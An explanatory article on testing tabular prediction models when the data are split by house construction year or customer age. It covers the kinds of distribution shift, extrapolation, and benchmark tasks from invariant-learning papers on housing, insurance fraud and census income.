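# Testing prediction models on housing, insurance and financial tables split by year or age

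## What it means to split a table by year or age

Researchers split a table by year or age to test a prediction model on records unlike those it was trained on. They choose one continuous column, such as a house's construction year or a customer's age, train the model on rows from one range of that column, and measure its errors on rows from another.

House prices make a convenient example. CRAN, the public archive of add-on packages for the statistical language R, distributes a table of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, all sold between 2 May 2014 and 27 May 2015. The first row describes a one-storey house with three bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,180 square feet of living space, built in 1955 and sold in October 2014 for about $220,000. The price is the target, written Y, which the model has to predict. The columns it predicts from are the inputs, written X. Here are the first five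 houses, with two ways of dividing them between training and testing:

| Year built | Living space (sq ft) | Price (rounded) | Random split | Split by year built, cut at 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1,180 | $220,000 | train | train |
| 1951 | 2,570 | $540,000 | test | train |
| 1933 | 770 | $180,000 | train | train |
| 1965 | 1,960 | $600,000 | test | test |
| 1987 | 1,680 | $510,000 | train | test |

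The random split assigns each house by chance, so over thousands of rows the two parts follow the same distribution. The split in the last column assigns houses by year built, with a cut at 1960. Year built is the split index, the continuous attribute that divides the table. A cut can also consist of two values. For example, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, trained one model of server load on most of the day and tested it on the hours between 10:00 and 15:00.

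### The parts of the table and the scores

A random split normally divides a table's rows into three parts. Researchers fit the model to the training set. They use the validation set, which they hold back from fitting, to choose settings, such as how deep a tree may grow, and to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only to compute the final score.

Splitting a table by year or age adds a second test set, made up of the records beyond the cut, to the usual training, validation and test sets. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of American voters divided in this way, but by region instead of year. It has 37,548 training records, 4,693 validation records, 4,694 test records from the same regions as the training data, and 23,103 more test records from the South, which is missing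 from the training data.

The in-distribution (ID) score is the score on held-out records from the training range, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the score on records beyond the cut. Papers call the difference the shift gap, but they don't all subtract in the same order. Loza and colleagues subtract OOD from ID, so a positive gap means the model did worse beyond the cut. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) subtracts ID from OOD, so its gap of −2.58 points of accuracy on the voting task also means the model did worse.

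A gap alone does not show that the model learned the wrong thing, because newer houses may be harder for any model to price. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the model from the training side with the best model that the same method can build from the test side's distribution. The relative regret is the first model's error on the test side divided by the second's, minus one. If a classifier trained on old houses is wrong about 30% of new ones, and a classifier trained on new houses is wrong about 20%, the relative regret is 50%. If both are wrong about 30%, it is zero, however large the gap.

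Some of any gap is also due to chance, because training involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices for each run. Loza and colleagues ran every experiment with five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

Ordinary training has a formal name, empirical risk minimisation or ERM. Given n training records, it looks for the model f that makes the average loss

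(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. The online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains the average as a practical substitute for the expected loss over the whole population. The substitution makes sense if the records come from the population on which the model will work, and a cut breaks that condition on purpose.

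ERM also ignores where in the range a record came from. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) defines it as minimising average loss over all training examples regardless of environment. An environment is a group of records that a researcher treats as coming from one distribution, typically houses from one decade. Invariant learning uses these groups to favour inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. Suppose price rises with living space at the same rate in every decade, while a large plot goes with high prices among houses of the 1910s and low prices among houses of the 1940s. ERM will use both columns, at whatever rates fit the pooled records best. An invariant learner should keep living space and ignore plot size, because a relation that held for five decades may also hold for a sixth.

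### What can change across a cut

The joint distribution of inputs and target factors into two pieces:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of house is. P(Y|X) describes the prices a given kind of house sells for. Either distribution can differ between the two sides of a split, and the two kinds of difference need different remedies.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. Suppose 20% of the houses before the cut and 60% of those after it have more than 2,000 square feet, but houses with the same features sell for the same price on both sides. The relation the model learned is still correct, but the model can do worse after the cut because it trained on few large houses. Liu and colleagues built such a case from census records of Californians, using a model to predict income. People aged 25 or under made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. The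 accuracy of a strong tree-based model fell by 11.2 points, and their method for breaking down such losses attributed none of the fall to a change in P(Y|X).

Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a three-bedroom, 1,180-square-foot house built in 1930 sells for $220,000, while one built in 1990 with the same entries in every column sells for $280,000 because of insulation and wiring that the table doesn't record. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns like these are why conditional shift is so common in tables. A row of a table often leaves out something that matters, whereas a photograph contains most of the information needed to identify the object in it.

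Under label shift, the share of each target value, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each target value, P(X|Y), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning recommends this assumption where the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Subsidence causes cracks in walls in the same way, so suppose a surveyor wants to predict subsidence from cracks. Among old houses 20% are subsiding, among new ones 5%, and in both groups 80% of subsiding houses and 10% of sound ones have cracks. The probability that a cracked house is subsiding is then 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, if it is old and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, if it is new. A pure label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) as well, and a model that learned the 67% from old houses will flag too many new ones as subsiding.

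The names for these shifts have long been used inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected rival definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of the usual meaning. Conditional shift is also called concept shift or Y|X-shift, but *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a model for tables, uses "conditional shift" to mean a change in P(X|Y) with the class proportions fixed.

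Researchers have also changed their minds about how often the pure cases occur. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, partly because they thought these were rarer than the others and partly because they thought them impossible to solve. Eleven years later, Gardner and colleagues wrote that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and conditional shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; enlarged in later revisions) found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind across 8 tables and 172 pairs of training and test distributions. The newer view is the better guide to what a split by year will produce because it rests on measurements of real tables.

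### Where the training data run out

Cutting a table by year or age leaves part of the year or age range with no training records, which the mixing of young and old Californians did not do. The support of P(X) is the set of X values with non-zero probability. If the training set stops at 1960, a house from 1987 lies outside its support. Liu and colleagues point out that P(Y|X) is undefined there, so one can compare the two sides of the cut only where both have records.

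Splitting a table of houses by year built poses different problems depending on whether year built is one of the inputs. If it is, the training and test inputs do not overlap, and the researcher cannot tell from the training data whether the relation between the inputs and price changed or continued past the cut. If the researcher deletes the column, the inputs can overlap, since a three-bedroom house of 1,180 square feet can appear on either side. Any effect of the year on price then shows up as conditional shift, meaning that houses with the same inputs have a different distribution of prices on each side.

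The standard correction for covariate shift also requires the training and test inputs to overlap. It multiplies the loss of each training record by p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of that input in the test data and q is its density in the training data. With the figures above, a house of more than 2,000 square feet gets a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3. For a house from 1987, q is zero, so the weight is infinite and there is no training record to apply it to.

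Prediction outside the training range is called extrapolation, and models differ in how they do it. For example, suppose the training data has four houses, built in 1920, 1930, 1940 and 1950, with prices of $200,000, $220,000, $240,000 and $260,000. A straight line through them rises by $2,000 a year. A decision tree sorts records into groups using yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then predicts the average target in each group. If its only question is whether the house was built before 1935, it has two groups and can predict only $210,000 or $250,000.

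| Year built | Straight line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | $220,000 | $210,000 |
| 1950 | $260,000 | $250,000 |
| 1980 | $320,000 | $250,000 |
| 2000 | $360,000 | $250,000 |

If prices kept climbing with the year of construction, the house from 1980 sells for $320,000 and the tree's prediction is $70,000 too low. If prices levelled off after the war and the house sells for $255,000, the line's prediction is $65,000 too high and the tree's is only $5,000 too low. Nothing in the four training records favours one outcome over the other.

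Gradient-boosted decision trees, or GBDTs, are the standard strong method for tables, and XGBoost is the best-known GBDT program. They add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before, but a sum of flat steps is still flat past the last threshold, so adding trees does not help with extrapolation. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) belongs to a line of work that fits a straight line inside each final group instead of an average. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) does the same specifically for extrapolation, so that predictions continue the trend of the training data as a linear model's would, which is an improvement only if the trend continues.

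Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested an extreme case. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into tables, sorted each table by its answer and held out the top fifth, so nearly every test answer was higher than every training answer. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average test answer. The median R² was −4.06 for XGBoost and −0.76 for a straight-line fit, while a quadratic formula reached 0.94. The best general-purpose method, at 0.76, was TabPFN v2.5, a tabular foundation model, meaning a network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new one by using its training records as context. The tables contain no noise, and sorting by the target is close to the worst case for tree-based models such as XGBoost. A split by year built is less severe because prices after the cutoff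 overlap with prices before it, and only the year itself falls entirely outside the training range.

### Why researchers cut tables this way

The usual reason for splitting by year or age is that a random split overstates how well a model will work on later records or other people. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, give the example of a firm that predicts future house prices from past sales. Housing policy and public mood change in the meantime, and the sales file has no column for either.

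Whether that argument applies depends on how the model will be used, so the table alone isn't enough to choose the right split. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark paper on tables, gives the example of two people with the same file of card transactions. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. Her unlabelled transactions come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split suits her, and a split by date would make her model look worse than it is.

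Splitting by a continuous column is also convenient, because it creates a shift between training and test data within a table one already has. Gardner and colleagues note that good tables are hard to find, since many hold personal data that nobody can collect at internet scale, and one of their medical tasks draws on more than 40,000 separate files. A continuous column also puts the groups in order. In *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, an early work on the idea, Wang, He and Katabi (2020) used patient age as their example. They criticized existing methods for treating groups as unrelated categories, when a patient of 50 has more in common with one of 45 than with one of 20.

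The columns that serve as a split index are of three kinds, and a cut means something different for each:

- **The date of observation**, such as the day of a sale, a claim or a loan. If every test record is later than every training record, the split is time-ordered, and it imitates what happens to Bob: at the moment of training, the test records did not exist yet.
- **A date that describes the object**, such as the year a house was built. King County's houses from 1933 and 1987 changed hands within the same thirteen months, so a cut at 1960 predicts nothing about the future. It asks whether what holds for one generation of houses holds for another. Few people would ever need to price new houses from old ones alone, and the split is better regarded as a stress test.
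- **A trait of a person**, usually age. Here the practical counterpart is easy to picture: an insurer whose customers are nearly all under 50 starts selling to people of 60, and has a model but no claims history for them.

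## The housing, insurance and income tables, and where each is cut

Researchers who work on invariant learning test their methods on the same few small public tables. The most common is a file of house sales, cut by year built. Liu, Hu and colleagues used it in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), alongside a car-insurance task and an income task. In *ZIN* (2022), Lin, Tan and colleagues used the house sales again but moved the cut from 1920 to 1950. In *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023), Lin and colleagues kept the 1950 cut, turned price prediction into a yes-or-no question, and added a table of insurance claims cut by the customer's age.

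| Task | Rows in the file | Inputs | Target | Training records | Test records | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Liu and colleagues (2021) | 21,613, if King County | 17 | sale price | built 1900–1920 | five later periods of about 20 years | root mean squared error |
| House prices, Lin and colleagues (2022) | 21,613 or 1,460 | 17 | price normalised among houses of the same year | built 1900–1950 | built after 1950, up to 2000 | mean squared error |
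| House prices, Lin and colleagues (2023) | 21,613 or 1,460 | 17 | above the year's average price or not | built 1900–1950 | built after 1950, up to 2000 | accuracy |
| Insurance fraud, Lin and colleagues (2023) | unknown | 13 | fraudulent claim or not | customers aged 19–49 | customers aged 50–64 | accuracy |
| Car insurance, Liu and colleagues (2021) | unknown | unknown | buys car insurance or not | sex goes with the outcome | sex goes against the outcome | accuracy |
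| Income, Liu and colleagues (2021) | 48,842 | 14 | income above $50,000 or not | 893 people from two groups by sex and race | all ten groups | misclassification rate |

### Three versions of the house-price task

Liu and colleagues sorted the houses by year built into six periods of about two decades each, because the relation between a house's features and its price may well vary over time. They trained on houses from 1900 to 1920, tested on each later period separately, and reported the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual price. Separate scores for the five later periods show whether errors grow with distance from the training period, which one pooled score would not. That distance is 80 years or more for the newest houses.

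Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known invariant learning method, needs training records already divided into environments. Liu and colleagues gave it two environments, houses built in the 1900s and houses built in the 1910s. The other methods in their comparison received the same records without the environment labels.

For *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues widened the training range to houses built in 1900–1950, split into five environments of a decade each. They tested on houses built after 1950 and up to 2000, and left out newer ones.

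They also changed the target to a price normalised among houses built in the same year. They do not give the formula, but the usual one subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose houses from 1925 sell for $300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000, and houses from 1985 sell for $600,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000. A house from 1925 that sold for $400,000 and a house from 1985 that sold for $800,000 then have the same target, +1. With this formula, a model that always predicts zero, the average for the year, has a mean squared error of 1, which is a useful baseline for scores on this task.

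Normalising makes the task easier but less realistic. The model no longer has to predict how the general level of prices differs for houses built after 1950, only which houses sell for more than others of the same age. But to convert a prediction of +1 for a 1985 house into dollars, a firm needs the average price of houses from that year, which it doesn't have if its records stop at 1950. A good score therefore means that the relation between features and relative price holds across the cut, not that the model can price newer houses.

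Lin and colleagues don't explain why they normalised prices, but the step suits their method, which uses year built to find environments. The method works only if the year adds no information about the target beyond what the stable inputs provide. Raw prices would break that condition if newer houses cost more for reasons not recorded in the other columns.

In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin and colleagues predict only whether a house sold for more than the average price in the same year. They don't say whether this is the year of construction or of sale. Construction is more likely, given the normalisation in *ZIN*, which has the same first author. A few very expensive houses pull the average up, so fewer than half of all houses sell for more than the average. A model that always answers "below average" is therefore right more than half the time, but Lin and colleagues don't report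 its exact accuracy.

The yes-or-no target also ignores the size of the errors. If the average is $300,000, valuing a $301,000 house at $299,000 counts as a mistake, but valuing a $900,000 house at $310,000 does not.

Other researchers have varied the task further. Later methods based on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes, keep the 1950 cut and the normalised price but use 15 inputs. A Gaussian-process method from 2023, which predicts from a record's similarity to the training records, reverses the split by training on houses built from 1980 to 2015 and testing on older ones. This is no less realistic than the original direction, since neither is a forecast, but it changes which houses the model learns from. Two papers can therefore both report a result on "house price prediction" while using different targets, cuts, directions and score units.

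### King County or Ames

The papers also leave some doubt about where the houses are. Liu and colleagues describe their data as sales from King County, which includes Seattle, but their footnote links to a prediction contest on the website Kaggle that uses houses in Ames, Iowa. *ZIN* and *Continuous Invariance Learning* give the same web address and don't mention a county.

OpenML's *house_sales* (2020), a public copy of the King County data, has 19 features besides the price and an identifier. The Ames competition file has 1,460 houses with prices and 79 features, and another 1,459 houses whose prices Kaggle withholds for scoring. Hugging Face's *House Prices Advanced Regression Techniques* lists the competition file's columns. Feng and Zhu (2023), in *R Programming*, distribute a different version of the Ames data, with 2,048 houses and 56 features, so a paper that uses Ames data needs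 to specify which file.

| | King County, Washington | Ames, Iowa (Kaggle competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with prices | 21,613 | 1,460 |
| Sold | May 2014 to May 2015 | 2006 to 2010 |
| Features | 19, including the sale date | 79 |
| Years built | 1900 to 2015 | 1872 to 2010 |
| Bathrooms | one column | four columns: full and half, above ground and in the basement |
| Location | postcode, latitude and longitude | neighbourhood |
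| Only in this file | waterfront, view | garage, fireplaces, kitchen quality |

Liu and colleagues almost certainly used the King County file in 2021. They name the county, and a follow-up by the same group gives construction years from 1900 to 2015, which rules out the Ames file because its last sale was in 2010. The number of inputs also roughly fits. King County has 18 features without the sale date, and Liu and colleagues list 17, including the year built, so they must have left out one other column. To get 17 inputs from Ames, they would have had to discard 62 of its 79 features, and they mention no such selection.

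The Gaussian-process experiment also fits only King County, because its training range runs to 2015.

It is unclear which of the two files *ZIN* uses. Lin and colleagues report 17 inputs, including the year built and the number of bedrooms, which are in both files. The count of 17 matches King County, and Peng Cui is an author of both *ZIN* and the 2021 paper. Both facts suggest King County, but neither proves it.

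The evidence is mixed on whether *Continuous Invariance Learning* uses the Ames or the King County table. Lin and colleagues again report 17 inputs, including "area of living room" and "overall condition rating". The first looks like a misreading of King County's column for living space in square feet, since neither file records the size of the living room. The second is close to the name of an Ames column, but King County also has a condition rating. The total-variation experiments, with 15 inputs that include the number of bathrooms and "locations", seem more likely to have used King County, where the number of bathrooms is a single column.

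Liu's released code for the 2021 paper doesn't help identify the dataset, since he describes it as containing the algorithm and the simulated data. King County is the best guess for all of these experiments, but the published descriptions of those in *ZIN* and *Continuous Invariance Learning* aren't enough to be sure.

Whether the data came from King County or Ames matters most for the normalised target. King County has almost 15 times as many priced houses, about 186 for each year of construction against about 10 in Ames. If prices within one year have a standard deviation of $100,000, an average over 186 houses is typically off by about $7,000, and an average over 10 houses by about $32,000. If the data came from Ames, a good part of the normalised target would be noise that no model could predict.

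OpenML lists 21,436 different identifiers for the 21,613 rows in the King County table, so 177 rows are repeat sales of a house already in the file. A random split can put one sale of a house in training and the other in the test set, which slightly inflates the ID score. A cut by year built keeps both sales on the same side because they have the same construction year. The repeat sales make up less than 1% of rows, so they explain very little of any gap.

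### Insurance fraud by the customer's age

The fraud task in *Continuous Invariance Learning* comes from a Kaggle table of vehicle insurance claims. After preprocessing, the table has 13 features covering the customer's demographics, the policy and the claim. Lin and colleagues trained on customers aged 19 to 49 and tested on those aged 50 to 64. For methods that need environments, they divided the training customers into five-year age bands.

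The paper does not report the number of claims, the number of test claims or the share of fraud. Its reference for the data leads to a Kaggle user's code notebook, not to a dataset. The paper does give enough detail to work out the size of its server-load task, which has 30 records for each of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or 43,200 in total. About 9,000 of these fall in the test hours.

Two articles in a student journal describe car-insurance files that could be candidates. *Fraud Detection in Auto Insurance Claims Using Advanced Machine Learning Models* describes a Kaggle file of 700 claims, 25% of them fraudulent. *Detecting Fraud Insurance Claims Using Machine Learning* describes a file of 15,419 claims, 923 (6%) of them fraudulent.

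The share of fraud suggests which file Lin and colleagues used. A model that never reports fraud is right about 75% of the time on the small file and 94% on the large one. Lin and colleagues report that ordinary training reached about 80% accuracy on held-out customers from the training ages and about 73% on the older customers. On the large file, 80% would be much worse than never reporting fraud, so the small file is the better match. This is still a guess, because researchers often rebalance a table with a rare class before training on it. If Lin and colleagues made the two classes equal in size, never reporting fraud would score 50%, and their figures would fit either file.

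If the small file is the right one, the results are hard to interpret. The best method in the paper scored 75% on the older customers. If a quarter of those customers' claims are fraudulent, a model can get that score by labeling every claim legitimate.

The share of fraud may also differ by age. Suppose 20% of the younger customers' claims and 27% of the older customers' claims are fraudulent. A model that never reported fraud would then be 80% accurate on the younger customers and 73% accurate on the older ones, the same drop as Lin and colleagues found for ordinary training, even though it had learned nothing. Ruling this out requires the share of fraud on each side of the cut, or a measure such as the proportion of frauds that the model catches.

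The test set may also be very small. If the file has 700 claims and a fifth come from customers aged 50 or over, there are 140 test claims, and each changes accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Lin and colleagues report an advantage of about two points for their method, which would be about three claims. The small file is also hard to learn from. In the student article about it, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) was right on 83% of its training records but only 52% of its validation records.

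### Shifts that researchers build themselves

In the housing and fraud tasks, the researchers only sorted the records, so any difference across the cut was already in the data. In the car-insurance task, Liu and colleagues created the difference by choosing which records to keep.

The target is described as whether a person will buy car insurance, and the inputs include vehicle damage, vehicle age and the annual premium. The people are probably existing customers of a health insurer. In Kaggle's *Learning From Imbalanced Insurance Data*, which looks closely related to this file, the target is whether last year's health-insurance customers would also be interested in vehicle insurance.

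Liu and colleagues selected records so that sex was associated with the outcome in the training data, with a strength they call r. In the test data they reversed the association, to −r. The training data had three environments, with r equal to 0.95, 0.9 and −0.8. By changing how many records came from each, they produced five overall strengths and ran the experiment at each one.

They don't define r for this task, but one can see the effect by treating it as the correlation between two yes-or-no variables that are each split evenly. Suppose 40% of the training records come from the first environment, 40% from the second and 20% from the third. The overall correlation is then

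0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.58

With a correlation of 0.58, a model that uses only sex is right for 79% of the training records. The same model is right for 21% of the test records, where the correlation is −0.58. Unless the other inputs are very informative, a model trained in the ordinary way will rely heavily on sex, which will lower its accuracy on the test data.

The third environment makes the task fair to invariant learning. The correlation between sex and the outcome has the same direction in the first two environments and reverses in the third, so the training data show that sex is unreliable. A method can discard an input only if the input's relation to the target varies within the training data. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs. In both of their training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, while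 the photographer's signature appears mostly on cat photographs in one environment and mostly on dog photographs in the other. A learner can find out that the signature is unreliable, but the background looks stable, and a model that relies on it will fail on photographs of cats on grass.

The housing data contain no such planted clue. If large plots go with high prices among houses built in the 1900s and also among those built in the 1910s, plot size looks stable to any method trained on those two decades, even if the relationship changes after 1920. Success on the car-insurance task therefore shows that a method can drop a shortcut when the training data expose it. This is weak evidence that the same method will help on a split by year built, where the training data may not reveal any shortcuts.

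The income task uses the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and colleagues divided the people into ten groups by sex and race. They trained on 693 people from one group and 200 from another, validated on 100 people from those two groups, and tested on all ten.

The groups are real, and the relation between sex, race and income within them is unaltered, but Liu and colleagues deliberately sampled the training groups unevenly to imitate data in which a few groups are common and the rest are rare. They trained on only 893 examples, fewer than 2% of the records, so some of the error on the other eight groups will come from the small sample rather than the shift. Sex and race have no order, unlike year or age, so no group is nearer to or farther from a cut, and the task cannot test extrapolation.

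## What the year or the age stands for, and what changes across the cut

Unlike sex and race, year built and customer age have an order, and researchers who split by them often treat that order as the passage of time. Liu and colleagues justified their housing split this way. A follow-up, *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), gave the example that the "pricing mode may change along the time" and added that later periods are further from the training data.

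These splits sort houses by date of construction, so they don't capture how pricing changes between dates of sale. Because of that change, a firm that trained a model on sales from 1990 would misprice houses in 2015.

### Old and new houses in one market

The King County file covers thirteen months of sales, as GeoDa Center's *KingCounty HouseSales2015* and moderndive's *House Sales in King County, USA* confirm, so there is almost no room for drift. Houses built in 1905 and 2005 had the same pool of buyers, who faced the same mortgage rates. The file has no sales from 1920, so it can't show whether buyers then valued a third bedroom differently from buyers in 2014.

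The Ames sales span five years, which is long enough for some drift, but a split by year built wouldn't measure it because houses of all ages sold throughout those years. Testing for drift requires a split by date of sale, such as training on the King County sales from 2014 and testing on those from 2015.

Some researchers may have deleted the column they would need for that. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, used nearly the same split as Liu and colleagues. They started with 20 columns and dropped three they considered useless: the zip code and two others, probably the identifier and the date of sale. That leaves 17 inputs, the number the other papers report.

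Liu and colleagues also found that the error of ordinary training rose sharply from one period to the next, which they take as a sign of distribution shift. But error can rise for other reasons. A model that is typically off by 20% will miss by $60,000 on a $300,000 house and by $120,000 on a $600,000 house. If newer houses are more expensive, its error in dollars rises even though it is no worse in relative terms.

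### Why the year of construction may still matter

Splitting houses by year built can be useful even without drift, because houses from different periods may follow different pricing rules in the same market. Zhao, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Invariant Learning for Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Exploration*, point to two factors that have no column in the table: builders used different materials in different periods, and some old houses have cultural heritage value.

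The relation between features and price can differ between old and new houses even when prices don't change over time. Suppose that buyers in 2014 pay $250 for each extra square foot in a house built in 1910, because it is a short walk from the city centre, and $150 in a house built in 1990 on the outskirts. A model trained on the old houses will overvalue size in the new ones.

The scores from Zhao and colleagues support the idea that vintage matters, although their paper doesn't measure the effect of materials or heritage. Their reversed split used a sample of 1,304 King County houses and tested on four groups of 20 years each, going back from the newest houses. The root mean squared error of a standard Gaussian process was 0.371 on the first group and 0.989 on the fourth, and the errors of all six methods rose steadily from group to group. Liu and colleagues went from old houses to new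 ones and also saw errors rise. Higher prices for newer houses could explain one of these patterns but not both. The distance in vintage between training and test houses seems to matter, but we can't tell from these scores whether that is because the mix of houses differs, because buyers price them differently, or because the models extrapolate badly from the year itself.

Zhao and colleagues also say that they chose older houses for testing because their value is harder to predict, citing a 1975 article on the monetary standard and price uncertainty between 1880 and 1973. Price uncertainty in 1900 would matter for a house sold in 1900, but it has no obvious bearing on one built in 1900 and sold in 2014. This is the same confusion between the date of sale and the date of construction.

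Year built also reflects which houses survived. The 1910 houses in a 2014 sales file are the ones nobody demolished, and owners were more likely to keep the good ones. A model trained on them learns from a selected group, whereas nearly every house built in 2010 is still standing.

### Age, period and cohort

A person's age is similarly ambiguous. In 2020, a 55-year-old customer has lived 30 years longer than a 25-year-old, and was also born in 1965 instead of 1995. Demographers distinguish the effects of age, period (the date of observation) and cohort (the generation, usually the year of birth). Any two determine the third, because year of birth equals year of observation minus age.

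Suppose an insurer looks at its claims in 2020 and finds 10 claims per 100 customers aged 30, 8 at age 40 and 6 at age 50. One explanation is that people become more careful as they get older. Another is that each generation claims more than the one before it, and that people keep their habits for life. Both explanations fit the 2020 figures exactly, but they lead to different forecasts for 2030:

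| Claims per 100 customers | Age 30 | Age 40 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in 2020 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Forecast for 2030 if only age matters | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Forecast for 2030 if only generation matters | 12 | 10 | 8 |

If the insurer has 10,000 customers aged 50 in 2030, it should expect 600 claims under the first explanation and 800 under the second, but it can't tell from the 2020 table which explanation is right.

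A second snapshot may not settle which explanation is right. Suppose the 2030 figures are 12, 10 and 8. They rule out the explanation by age alone and fit the explanation by generation. But they also fit a third explanation, in which claims fall by 2 with each decade of age while something that affects everybody, such as a new law, raises claims by 2 between 2020 and 2030. If the law was a one-off change, claims at each age will stay at their 2030 level, whereas under the generational explanation they will keep rising.

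The problem is general. Suppose that claims depend on the three influences through straight lines:

claims = a × age + p × year + c × year of birth

If a, p and c are the slopes for age, year and year of birth, no amount of data can determine their true values. Year of birth is year minus age, so adding any number k to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged. Data can identify a bend, such as a jump at age 65 that appears in every year, but separating the straight-line trends requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that the year had no effect.

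Houses have the same three time measures: years since construction, year of sale and year of construction. In the King County file the year of sale hardly varies, so "100 years old" and "from 1914" describe nearly the same houses. The file therefore can't separate the effects of wear and tear, which come with age, from those of the original materials, which depend on the year of construction.

In the fraud task, if the claims come from a short period, a fall in accuracy between customers under 50 and customers of 50 to 64 could be due to age or generation. The split still tests whether a model works on another group of customers at the same time, which is what an insurer about to sell to older people needs to know. It doesn't show how the model will do when today's 45-year-olds turn 55. Testing that would require records of the same generation at both ages.

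### Two readings of one housing split

Researchers also disagree about what kind of shift the housing split contains. Yu and colleagues treat it as covariate shift, but Liu and colleagues expect the relation between features and price to vary, which is conditional shift. The two groups share some members and use almost identical cuts.

The formal assumptions of Liu and colleagues are closer to covariate shift than their discussion of changing prices suggests. They assume that some inputs have the same relation to the target in every environment, and that the target is a function of these stable inputs plus noise independent of all the inputs. The remaining inputs therefore add nothing once the stable ones are known. If both conditions hold in every environment, P(Y|X) is the same in all of them. But if buyers paid $15,000 for an extra bedroom in old houses and $5,000 in new ones, no function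 of the stable inputs would capture the price, and the second condition would fail.

Covariate shift can still make a single column misleading. Suppose price depends only on living space, and large plots go with large houses among the old ones but with small houses among the new ones. A large plot alone then predicts a high price before the cut and a low price after it, although two houses with the same living space and plot size sell for the same price on both sides. This is why Yu and colleagues try to remove unstable inputs even though they assume that P(Y|X) is constant.

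A flexible model with plenty of data would not need that help, because it would learn that plot size is irrelevant once living space is known. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately give the model the wrong form in their simulations, because ordinary regression could otherwise find the stable inputs by itself. So if the housing split is pure covariate shift, special methods should help mainly because the old houses are few or the model is too simple.

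Lin and colleagues take a third position in *ZIN*. They treat the direct causes of the target as the stable inputs and allow other inputs, such as a tax assessment based on the sale price, to be effects of the target. If the assessor changes the formula, the relation between the assessment and the price changes, and so does P(Y|X) for any model that uses the assessment. The relation between the price and its causes stays the same.

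The three positions call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, a firm can give more weight to old houses that resemble new ones. If the price of a given kind of house has changed, reweighting won't fix the model, and the firm needs sales of newer houses or columns that account for the difference. Both Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues assume their reading rather than infer it from the data. Liu and colleagues call it "fairly reasonable" to assume that relations vary, and Yu and colleagues build covariate shift into the definition of their problem.

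### What normalising the price does to the shift

The normalised target in *ZIN* also affects the kind of shift in the split. The usual formula removes each vintage's price level and spread but keeps the order of its houses, so the task becomes close to ranking the houses within a vintage by price.

The researchers need the prices of other 1985 houses to compute the target for a 1985 house, and all of those houses are on the test side of the cut. This is harmless for scoring because they already have the answers, but an error of 0.5 corresponds to more dollars in a vintage whose prices vary more.

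Normalising can remove a conditional shift. Suppose old and new houses come in the same sizes, but new ones cost $150,000 more at every size for reasons the table leaves out. A model trained on the raw prices of old houses will predict $150,000 too little for every new house. Normalising prices within each group removes this difference, because it subtracts the group's average price.

Normalising prices within each construction year can also create a conditional shift where there was none. Suppose every house sells for $200 per square foot, whatever year it was built. Houses from 1925 average 1,500 square feet and houses from 1985 average 2,500, with a standard deviation of 500 square feet in both years. A 2,000-square-foot house sells for $400,000 in either year, so there is only covariate shift. But the average price is $300,000 for 1925 and $500,000 for 1985, with a standard deviation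 of $100,000 in both years. The normalised price of the 2,000-square-foot house is therefore +1 if it was built in 1925 and −1 if it was built in 1985.

A model that learned the 1925 relation perfectly would be wrong by 2 on every 1985 house, giving a mean squared error of 4, four times that of a model that always predicts zero. On raw prices, the same kind of model would have made no errors.

| How newer houses differ | Relation between inputs and raw price | Relation between inputs and normalised price |
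|---|---|---|
| They cost $150,000 more at every size | changes | stays the same |
| They are larger, at the same price per square foot | stays the same | changes |
| Plot size matters more, relative to living space | changes | changes |

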